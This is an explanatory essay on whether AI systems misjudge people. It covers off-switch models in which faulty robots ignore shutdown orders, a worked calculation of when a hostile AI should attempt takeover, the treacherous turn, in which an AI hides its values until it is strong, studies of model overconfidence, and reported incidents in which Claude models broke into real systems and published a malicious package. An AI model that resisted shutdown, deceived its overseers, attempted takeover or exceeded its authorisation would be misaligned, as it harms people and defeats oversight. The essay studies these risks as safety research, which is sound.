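Both versions of this robot combine their starting beliefs with the evidence by Bayes's rule, which is the best method if those beliefs are right. Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that uses maximum likelihood, which ignores starting beliefs and finds the preferences that would make her orders most probable. An order for coffee is most probable if she prefers coffee, whatever her error rate, so the maximum-likelihood robot brings coffee the first time. In general, a wrong β changes this robot's estimate of how strong her preferences are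 but not its ranking of her options, so it acts as it would with the right β.

Maximum likelihood therefore protects against underestimating people, but it can make the robot wrong more often. If the owner's β really is 5, a robot that follows her first order brings the right drink 55% of the time, while one that sticks with tea is right 80% of the time. The proof also assumes that people are noisily rational. Someone who makes the same mistake every time would mislead a maximum-likelihood robot, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't fit the model exactly.

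### Good reasons that look like mistakes

A robot can also misjudge a person's orders because its model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening because coffee keeps her awake, but the model doesn't include the time of day. Her orders would look inconsistent, and if the robot estimated her error rate from them, it would conclude that she was unreliable, even though every order was sensible.

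Milli and colleagues simulated robots with this kind of gap. A robot whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person was less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary at first but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers include too many features rather than too few, and that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve.

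They also suggest a way for the robot to test whether its model is missing something. A maximum-likelihood robot with a complete model should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. So the robot can obey for a trial period, such as ten orders, and check how often it would have agreed with each order if that order had been the first. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The robot therefore treats surprising orders as a sign that its model may be wrong before it concludes that the person is. In simulations, this robot did better when features were missing from its model and no worse when none were.

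*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes the test but still behaves wrongly afterwards. CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. The robot can't tell a better action from a worse one, so during the trial it sees the person choosing "the same" action each time and predicts her choices perfectly. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to do so.

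Carey's main example involves a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 points or −50, with equal chances. Only the person knows which value it has. In one robot out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 points or 54. The faulty robot always takes the risky option and loses 50 points half the time, which is 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 2.5 points, more than a working robot can gain.

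Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help. Carey's faulty robot believes that the risky option is good in every possible case, so it can explain an order to shut down only as a mistake. It dismisses the order even though it assumes that people choose the best action more than 99% of the time.

An AI's low opinion of a person's judgement can come from a mistake about what that person wants, which limits what better estimates of people can achieve. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) includes a comment with a mild example. An AI is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she has a bias against admitting to such a plain taste. Its low opinion of her judgement comes from its mistake about ice cream, and would disappear if the AI were less certain about what she likes.

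Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't help either. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute over these models, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it might have a reason to ask people about that, but none to ask whether they want paperclips.

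Carey concludes that an off switch should be a small, separately checked piece of software that shuts the robot down on command, regardless of how the robot reasons about people and even if the rest of its program is wrong. In the example, this makes an average score of 0.9 points possible, because the person can tell the robot to take the safe option and shut it down if it disobeys. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it has an incentive to do so, because it may receive an order it judges mistaken. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is unreliable. In Carey's examples, too large a reward makes it shut down when it should be working, and an exactly matching reward fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

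### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old version of the person's operating system or the new one. The AI knows which version the code suits, and the person knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

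| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She refuses if she has the old version, because running the code would lose her 1 point on average, and agrees if she has the new one. The average result is 1 point. The best plan, which yields 1.75 points, is for the AI to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. She then knows the code is new whenever the AI asks.

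The AI in this plan bypasses her because it knows something she doesn't and has no way to tell her, not because it underestimates her. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and earn 2 points on average.

Suppose the AI underestimated her knowledge and assumed that she didn't know which version she had. It would still run old code, which gains 1 point on average, but it would see no benefit in asking her about new code, which seems equally likely to gain or lose 5 points. The average result would fall from 1.75 points to 0.5. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything that the person knows. An AI that wrongly believed it knew everything she knew would therefore see no reason to ask her anything.

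Garber and colleagues found cases where giving people more information makes an AI defer to them less. In a version with three operating systems, the AI always asks before running code when the person knows only roughly which system she has. If she knows exactly, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 point to 1.33, so an AI that defers less does not always have a lower opinion of the person.

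A robot may also fail to ask because it expects to be ignored. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which would lose her 840 points on average, and a 70% chance that the quick retrieval will gain her 430. On balance she expects to gain 49 points, so she would approve. The robot foresees that asking would bring a 100-point penalty without changing her decision, so it goes ahead and the stack falls.

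The robot has predicted her correctly, but only because she doesn't treat a request as a warning. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that her preferences would lead her to do so. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points whenever there is a hazard.

Now suppose she has learned to treat requests as warnings, but the robot still expects her to approve everything. The robot underestimates her, and because it doesn't ask, it can't discover its mistake. In Tong's repeated version of the game, this can be corrected in two ways. She can learn about the hazard from accidents, or the robot can ask even though it expects no response, so that she takes the warning into account in the next round. The example is somewhat artificial, because the robot can only ask or go ahead. A real robot that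 knew the shelf was failing should be able to drop the plan.

### When asking is expensive

Freedman and Gleave examined what happens when the robot has many tasks to do. Suppose it has 100 rounds to play, and the person responds to its first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot accepts her judgement that the proposal was bad, but it treats "shut down" as meaning only "don't do that". It may have another idea that she would like, so it ignores the order and proposes that in the next round. Adding a "wait" button solves the problem, because a person who chooses "shut down" over "wait" must want the robot to shut down.

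People also judge longer tasks less well. A person can easily judge whether a robot should pick up a mug, but not whether a plan with hundreds of steps will turn out well. The more complicated a robot's plans become, the more reason it has to discount a person's approval or refusal, even if it estimates her judgement accurately. It could ask about one small step at a time, but she would have to answer so often that the robot would be almost useless. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking has any downside, a robot that is certain of a person's preferences will never ask, even if her judgement is perfect.

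Freedman and Gleave add that the robots in their examples usually fail in fairly harmless ways. They pause, wait for information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. This is reassuring about robots with accurate models, but it doesn't cover robots with faulty models, like Carey's.

A robot could also learn from experience when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a robot that learns through rewards to defer when risks are high and act alone when they are low. It defers because deferring was rewarded, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences. By the same reasoning, a robot trained mostly on cases where human intervention made things worse could learn not to ask, without forming an explicit estimate of human judgement.

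### Should a superior mind be humble?

In the models above, a robot defers only when it expects deference to produce better results. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for a more general restraint in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He proposes that designers make very capable AI systems humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone.

His example of humility is a professor teaching Kant. The professor knows far more than the students and could win any argument with them, but can still admit that a student may be right about a particular passage. It may help the professor to imagine an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and an AI could similarly imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view. The professor can still recognize that the students are weaker scholars, but humility guards against inferring that they must be wrong whenever they disagree.

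Caution means testing a plan on a small scale and waiting to see how people react. Acting multilaterally means seeking the support of people, and perhaps of other AI systems, before doing anything disruptive. Schwitzgebel argues that if everyone does whatever they personally calculate to be best, a single mistaken agent can impose a result that 99% of people oppose. A cautious system would hold back even if it were confident that the 99% were wrong.

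Schwitzgebel also suggests a version inspired by Daoism, in which an AI values people as a nature lover values wild animals, and lets them be. An anonymous reader objected that this attitude could permit an AI to manage people or experiment on them. A nature lover may leave animals alone without thinking they have anything to say about how to run the reserve. The professor's attitude is safer in this respect because it requires the AI to listen to people and consider whether they are right.

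The main objection to humility is that deferring to people who are wrong does harm. In the worked example, a robot that always asks loses 0.125 points whenever the person's β is 1. If the robot knows that β is either 0.1 or 1, it should ask only if it is at least 61% sure that β is 0.1. Always asking will sometimes make the person worse off. Requiring wide support also lets more people block a useful action, and delay can do harm in an emergency.

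The case for deferring is much stronger when a mistake would be disastrous. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of losing 50 points, the person had to stop at least 36% of bad actions for asking to be worth it. If the possible loss is 85 points instead, she has to stop only 21%. A robot can then do better by asking even if it has a low opinion of her judgement, and even if that opinion is right.

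## Could a hostile AI act too early because it underrates its opponents?

The robots in the off-switch game aim to do what is best for people. An AI whose aims conflict with people's has to decide instead whether and when to act against them. Nobody has observed a system making this decision, so the arguments about it rest on simple models and on tests of how well AI systems judge their own chances of success.

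### Acting, waiting or cooperating

Suppose a hostile system can try to seize control now, try later when it is stronger, or cooperate with people indefinitely. Success is worth 100 points to it. Failure is worth 0, because people shut it down. Cooperation is worth 50, because it gets the system part of what it wants.

Suppose a hostile AI must get past five independent defences, such as security teams, each with a 25% chance of stopping it. If it acts now, its chance of success is 0.75⁵, or 24%. If it waits, it will become strong enough to cut each defence's chance of stopping it to 5%, but there is a 20% risk that people will discover its aims first and shut it down. If success is worth 100 points to the AI, waiting is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or 62 points.

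The table shows how the decision changes with the system's opinion of the defences.

| Believed chance that each defence would stop it now | Act now | Wait, then act | Cooperate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 47 | 50 | Cooperate |
| 25% (the truth) | 24 | 62 | 50 | Wait |
| 10% | 59 | 72 | 50 | Wait |
| 5% | 77 | 76 | 50 | Act now |

The system in the last row underrates people's ability to notice and respond. It expects to win 77% of the time and actually wins 24%. It sees little reason to wait and get stronger, because it already expects to win and waiting risks discovery.

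In this example, only a large error makes the system act too early. A system that puts each defence at 10% still waits. A smaller error is enough if waiting is riskier. If the risk of discovery were 50%, waiting would be worth only 39 points and an accurate system would cooperate, but a system that put each defence at 10% would act at once.

The error also makes the system less likely to win. The system that judges its opponents accurately waits and succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 24% for the one that underrates them. Teaching a hostile system not to underrate its opponents could therefore make it more dangerous, unless it came to rate them highly enough to cooperate.

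### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why strength would change the AI's behaviour. A strong enough agent can take by force what it previously had to trade for, and can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. In the table, this is the choice to wait, which works only if the system can tell when it has become strong enough.

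*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the treacherous turn into three stages. At first, the AI can do only simple tasks that people want done, so its own values make no difference. Later it realises that its values differ from people's and that they would reprogram it if they knew, so it pretends to share theirs. Finally, it becomes strong enough to take control.

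The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that an AI would get through the middle stage. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that a system with little computing power to spare would find it easier to hold human values than to fake them, because lies soon get complicated. He therefore expects an AI to adopt people's values if they teach it consistently as it grows to human level, though he allows that this may be truer of some designs than others. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests looking for such turns in AIs below human level.

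Goertzel's view implies that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it learned to hide them, which Baum and his co-authors called a "sordid stumble." An AI could stumble without planning an attack or having any opinion of its opponents. The stumble would involve underestimation only if the AI tried to hide its values and wrongly expected people not to notice.

Baum and colleagues point out that an AI with little skill at deception could still succeed if nobody was looking hard. The LessWrong entry also gives a reason to doubt that the stumble would come first. Many kinds of training reward general ability, but few reward having exactly the same goals as a human, so the ability to deceive might develop before good values do.

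### The first system to try

Another reason to expect early failures, according to the blogger titotal, is that the first hostile system to act would probably be one that overestimated its chances, even if most judged theirs well.

titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 hostile AIs, each of which estimates how many years it needs to prepare. The right answer is ten years, which would give an AI an 80% chance of winning. The estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, because the AI with the lowest estimate went first. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most, even if the bids are right on average.

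One bad estimate among many is enough to cause an early attack, even if AIs in general don't underrate people. An AI could make that error by underrating people, overrating itself or misjudging the task. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically came after 7.5 years. With three, the chance that none of them acted too soon would be one in eight.

In another version, developers release better AIs over five years, the preparation needed falls from ten years to one, and the AIs' errors shrink. In half of the runs, the first attack came within 1.7 years, and it was typically more than seven years premature. But titotal also found that if the earliest AIs needed 100 years to prepare, even the overconfident ones were still preparing when much better AIs arrived, and a well-prepared AI attacked first. When the earliest AIs needed 70 years instead, the first attack was premature again.

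titotal presents these models as illustrations, and they depend on some strong assumptions. The AIs' errors are independent, but copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, as would models trained on similar data. If all 1,000 AIs shared the same error, they would in effect make one estimate, with an even chance of being too high or too low. A cautious AI could also allow for its own fallibility by waiting until it was almost certain to win. titotal's answer is that some AIs might do this but there is no reason to expect it of all of them.

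The argument also depends on a wide gap between being able to attempt a takeover and being able to succeed. titotal thinks the gap is enormous, because a takeover would involve many tasks that an AI could not practise. If AI improved so fast that it crossed the gap in weeks, there might be no time for a failed attempt. Go programs went from beating good players to beating everyone within months, but they could practise by playing millions of games.

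### How well do models predict their own success?

Current language models often overestimate their chances on ordinary work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether this leads to bad decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. Accepting every contract would break even on average, while a model that knew its limits perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

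Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after seeing itself fail about half the time. The models' choices were roughly rational given those estimates, so their poor decisions came from forecasts that were too high. The system in the timing example acts too early for the same reason.

Some models learned to avoid losses without learning to forecast well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only slightly, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning almost nothing. A hostile system that was overconfident but disliked risk might likewise wait. Barkan and colleagues think that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits some risks from misaligned AI for now, but they warn that this knowledge could improve rapidly.

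The errors can be very large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reviewing the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
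| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Gemini's error is about as large as the one that makes the system in the timing example act at once. Its average estimate before starting work was even higher, at 99%. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But Opus 4.5 was underconfident three-quarters of the way through its work, when its average estimate was only 17%, below its true success rate. These low estimates were of little use because they were about as low for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed.

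Newer measurements show smaller errors for at least one strong model. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) measured how well models predicted their success at command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, the frontier model in the comparison, was too optimistic by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the errors grew to 15 and 41 points. An error of 13 or 15 points would not change the decision in the timing example.

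*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Taking control from people would presumably be very hard, so if the same pattern applied, a system would tend to overestimate its chances.

None of these tasks had an opponent, so the results show that models overrate themselves, but not whether they underrate people. The two errors have the same effect in the timing calculation, because the decision depends only on how likely the system thinks it is to succeed. But a system that forecasts badly on programming tasks might forecast better or worse when people are trying to stop it.

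### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Models can also be overconfident about their situation. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic explained that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It revised this explanation in September after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had shown "biased reasoning" by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and "recklessness" by pursuing the task even when it could do harm.

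The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Investigators later showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The gap was smaller for an unreleased research model, which classed 31% of the evidence as real while deciding whether the internet was simulated and 66% when it saw each piece separately.

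Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge possible harm as the incident went on. Investigators replayed the incident, pausing at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers said they might, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

Evidence also affected the model's statements more than its actions. When investigators added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the internet was real rose from 11% to 88%. It took unauthorised actions about 45% of the time both with and without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package there, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated site instead.

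This is overconfidence about the situation, and nothing in the assessment shows that it came from contempt for people. Mythos 5 came closest to underestimating an opponent when it mistook the security companies' scanners that installed the package for scripted characters in the exercise. It misjudged whether the defenders were real, not how competent they were. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed it to attack.

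These were not early attempts by a hostile AI either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. It could not determine how much the models believed their own reasoning. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions, and tools for reading its internal activity showed weak signs of unexpressed doubts.

The incidents show that once a model has committed to a plan, it can hold on to a mistaken belief despite a lot of contrary evidence. A hostile system that reasoned this way might explain away signs that its opponents were stronger than it had expected, and so act too early. Newer models seem less prone to this behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

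### After a failed attempt

A failed attempt can still kill many people. In one of titotal's scenarios, an AI releases a virus that is too weak to defeat humanity but kills several thousand people. In the timing example, the accurate system tries and fails in 18% of cases, because people sometimes stop it beforehand and it usually wins when it acts. The system that underrates its opponents tries and fails in 76% of cases. People are still better off facing the second system unless a failed attempt does at least two-thirds as much harm as a successful one.

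An AI may act early because it has little to lose, so a failed attempt would not prove that it had underrated its opponents. Suppose the system in the example expects a newer model to replace it soon. It has only a 20% chance of lasting until it is ready, and cooperating until then is worth 10 points. Waiting is now worth 15 points and acting at once is worth 24, so it acts while correctly expecting to fail. titotal also mentions a system that values victory so highly that it would attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. To distinguish these cases from underestimation, investigators would need to know what the system expected.

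titotal hopes that failed attacks would serve as warnings and lead to strict controls on AI, pointing to how strongly governments reacted to the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl disaster. A feeble attack might reassure people instead, but titotal doubts that they would dismiss a series of increasingly serious ones.

Kendiukhov (2026) is much less hopeful. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov argues that most stories of AI takeover focus on whether a very intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation, and neglect the possibility that a moderately capable AI could win because people respond badly. In Kendiukhov's scenarios, people ignore or play down early warnings, including deaths. Officials order a company to switch off its safety measures, companies reject precautions that would raise costs by 2%, and some people openly help a hostile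 AI.

If each defence in Kendiukhov's timing example really had only a 5% chance of stopping the system, a system that believed this would not be underestimating anyone. It would be right to act at once, and it would win 77% of the time. This is an inference from Kendiukhov's argument, which does not discuss what a hostile AI would believe about people.

The post supports its low assessment of people with examples of carelessness at AI companies. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a training signal, so training pushed a model towards the sexually explicit text it was supposed to discourage. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. These examples show that experts make basic mistakes in routine work, but are weaker evidence about how people would respond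 to an open attack.

The Claude incidents provide mixed evidence about how quickly people notice real intrusions. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 outside machines that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software, although one of them leaked credentials that let Mythos 5 into a real database. But Anthropic had not foreseen such serious misbehaviour from its testing before release, and its first search of its records missed a January incident that it found only in August. The company has since learned from these failures, adding tests for this behaviour and stronger monitoring.

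One commenter on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that widespread incompetence would hold AI back too. AI development depends on working chip factories and research laboratories. A clumsy AI might do enough damage to shut these down while leaving many people alive, and the remaining AIs would then have no easy way to become more capable.

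## Which analogies from war, nature and chess hold up?

Arguments about powerful AI often borrow from history, nature and chess. One argument is that a superior machine might lose to people, since an imperial army once lost a battle to men with spears. Another is that a few machines might bring down our society, since a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down two empires.

Few of the famous cases meet the three conditions needed to support the claim that underestimation makes strong agents lose. The losing side must have been stronger. Someone on that side must have recorded a low opinion of the opponent before the defeat, because losers often blame complacency afterwards. And the low opinion must have helped cause the defeat.

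### Isandlwana, 1879

In January 1879, a British army under Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa. Chelmsford camped with his main column at Isandlwana hill. On 22 January, he led more than half the column away to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding a few miles from the camp. Reinforcements brought the camp's force to about 1,800 British, colonial and African troops, with modern rifles and two field guns. More than 20,000 Zulus, most of them armed only with spears and shields, overran the camp within hours and killed over 1,300 of its defenders.

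In 1878, Chelmsford promised to show the Zulus how "hopelessly inferior" they were in fighting power, although he knew they had more men (National Army Museum, *Zulu War*). That year he also said he expected British rifles to surprise them so much that they would "not be formidable after the first effort" (The Heritage Portal, *Smoke and Mirrors*). He was right about their numbers and their weapons, but he underestimated how fast they could move and how well they could fight.

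This opinion affected his decisions. His own regulations called for a trench or a ring of wagons around a camp, and he ordered neither. In *The Many Battles of Isandlwana*, Thompson reviews more than a century of writing on the battle and finds general agreement that Chelmsford underrated the Zulus and did not expect them to attack the camp. An official British inquiry in August 1879 named this low estimate of the Zulus as the main cause of the defeat.

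Historians give other causes too. Chelmsford had practical reasons for not fortifying the camp, since the ground was stony and he needed the wagons to fetch supplies. His scouts failed to find the main Zulu army. Colonel Durnford, who arrived with the reinforcements, soon led some of them away. Colonel Pulleine, whom Chelmsford had left in charge, spread his infantry in a line far in front of the camp instead of drawing them together.

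Pulleine's mistake may also go back to Chelmsford. Several historians whom Thompson cites say the line resembled the one Chelmsford had prescribed before the invasion for fighting Africans in the open. If so, Chelmsford's model of his opponent was part of his officers' standing instructions, and it shaped the battle while he was miles away.

Some writers argue that the Zulus lured Chelmsford out of the camp. If they did, he also underestimated their ability to plan. Thompson is sceptical, because the Zulu army did not attack until British scouts stumbled on it. Several accounts hold that the army meant to wait a day because of the new moon. The story of the lure also suited Chelmsford's defenders, since a clever enemy made him look less foolish.

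Other battles in the same war help to show whether his lack of precautions mattered.

| Battle in 1879 | British position | British-led force | Zulu force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, January | Thin line in front of an unfortified camp | About 1,800 | Over 20,000 | Zulu victory |
| Rorke's Drift, January | Fortified mission station | About 150 | About 4,000 | British victory |
| Khambula, March | Trenches and fortifications | About 2,000 | Over 20,000 | British victory |
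| Ulundi, July | Tight square with machine guns and artillery | About 5,000 | 12,000 to 20,000 | British victory |

The British won when they fought from a prepared position or in close formation, even when the Zulus outnumbered them by more than ten to one. The comparison is imperfect because the battles differed in other ways, and one early critic of Chelmsford doubted that even a fortified camp at Isandlwana could have held out. Still, Isandlwana comes close to meeting all three conditions.

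It was also only one battle. Britain sent reinforcements, and by August it had captured the Zulu king and broken up his kingdom. More than a thousand people on Chelmsford's own side died because of his mistake, but Britain was strong enough to recover.

### Adwa, 1896

On 1 March 1896, an Italian army attacked the forces of the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II near the town of Adwa. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and nearly 4,000 became prisoners. Italy then had to recognise Ethiopia's independence. Adwa fits the claim much less well than Isandlwana does, although it looks like another case of a colonial power that despised its opponent.

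The Italians had the weaker army. They had between 14,500 and 17,800 men, while Menelik had at least 73,000, most with modern rifles. Many of the Italians were inexperienced conscripts with older guns. Italy was more industrialized than Ethiopia, but little of that advantage had reached the battlefield.

Oreste Baratieri, the Italian commander at Adwa, did not have a low opinion of the Ethiopians. The night before the battle, he told his generals that food would run out in less than five days and suggested a retreat, but they pressed him to attack. One of them, Vittorio Dabormida, said that Italy would rather lose two or three thousand men than retreat in dishonour. The actual losses were more than three times as high, but Dabormida was talking about honour and may not have meant the number as a forecast. The government in Rome was also demanding action, and Baratieri's replacement was on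 the way. He may have attacked because waiting looked worse, as a hostile AI might if it expected to be replaced.

The attack then went wrong for reasons that had little to do with underestimating the Ethiopians. Three brigades were supposed to occupy neighbouring heights and cover one another with fire. The Italians' map put the name of one objective in the wrong place, so General Albertone followed his local guides to a hill farther west and was isolated. Baratieri sent Dabormida to help him, but Dabormida marched into the wrong valley and left a gap of about two miles in the Italian line. Even then Menelik considered retreating, until Empress Taytu and one of his commanders persuaded him to send in 25,000 reserves.

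Politicians in Rome are more likely to have underestimated Ethiopia. In January 1895, fewer than 4,000 troops under Italian command beat about 19,000 Ethiopians at Coatit, which could have led the government to expect another easy win. But that December, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian force of more than 2,000 at Amba Alagi, so Rome also had a warning before Adwa. Without a record of what ministers expected, Adwa is weak evidence of underestimation.

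### How often do weaker sides win?

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examines wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and it won more often as time went on. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as unequal if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. This gave him 197 conflicts, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences.

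His explanation is that weak sides do better when the two sides use different types of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's army, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight. In his results, strong sides won about three-quarters of the wars in which both sides used the same type, and weak sides won nearly two-thirds of the others.

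Arreguín-Toft illustrates the idea with the 1974 boxing match between George Foreman and Muhammad Ali. Foreman hit harder, and he had practised against nimble partners because he expected Ali to move around the ring. Ali instead leaned back on the ropes, which absorbed much of the force of the punches, and knocked Foreman out once Foreman was tired. Foreman may have been right that he was the stronger man, but he had trained for a different strategy from the one Ali used.

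These figures don't show that 30% of strong sides underestimated their opponents. A government that correctly puts its chance of winning at 70% may reasonably go to war if it stands to gain enough, and such governments will still lose 30% of the time. Strong countries can also lose for a reason that involves no misjudgement. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued that they care less about small wars than the weak countries fighting for survival, so they give up sooner.

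Vietnam is a clearer example of a wrong estimate. Arreguín-Toft notes that American strategists assumed North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South once its casualties reached a certain level. By 1967, US defence secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that reaching that level would mean something close to genocide. The Americans could measure North Vietnam's weapons fairly well, but they badly underestimated how much loss it would accept.

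It is also unclear which side in these wars corresponds to an AI. Strength is measured as population times soldiers, which leaves out intelligence and skill. A brilliant AI system with few machines and no army would count as the weak side, and humanity as the strong one.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that people tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and that this helps explain why both sides in a war can expect to win. He and his colleagues tested part of the idea in 2006 by having volunteers play the leaders of rival countries in a computer game. The players who most overrated their chances were more likely to attack.

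The experiment supports the idea that overconfidence starts conflicts. It offers less evidence about why a stronger side would lose one, because neither player began with a large advantage. The players may also have overrated themselves rather than underrated their opponents.

### Small forces that won

The Spanish conquests in the Americas seem to support the opposite view, since a small but better-equipped group defeated a much larger one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests, and the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean, to argue that a group can take over without having more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He said in a later talk that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

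Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of many local allies. The Aztecs had earlier driven him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. When he returned for the final assault in 1521, according to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors from local peoples who opposed the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed many people on all sides.

Critics of the essay argue that disease, which killed much of the Aztec army's leadership, did more than weapons or tactics to defeat the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accepted that the conquests depended on some existing disorder, but he considered such disorder common. He thought it mattered most that the Spaniards could find local groups willing to join them. Pizarro found similar conditions in Peru, where the Inca empire was coming out of a civil war.

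These cases also suggest that a capable minority needs to judge weaker groups accurately. If Cortés had judged his local allies by their lack of steel and horses, he might not have thought them worth recruiting. An AI that dismissed people this way could miss its best chance of gaining power.

Pizarro's victory may also have involved an underestimate, but by the side with more men. In 1532, the Inca ruler Atahualpa had a large army nearby when he agreed to meet Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca. Spanish accounts describe him arriving with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked and took him prisoner. The Incas left no written account of his thinking, so his low opinion of the Spaniards is a plausible guess. If it is right, people today are in Atahualpa's position, and the lesson is that they might underrate a small number of AI systems.

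### Emus and bacteria

A popular example from nature is Australia's "Emu War" of 1932. Farmers in Western Australia were losing crops to about 20,000 emus, and the government sent soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered into small groups that were hard to hit. After about a month, the officer in charge, Major Meredith, reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds.

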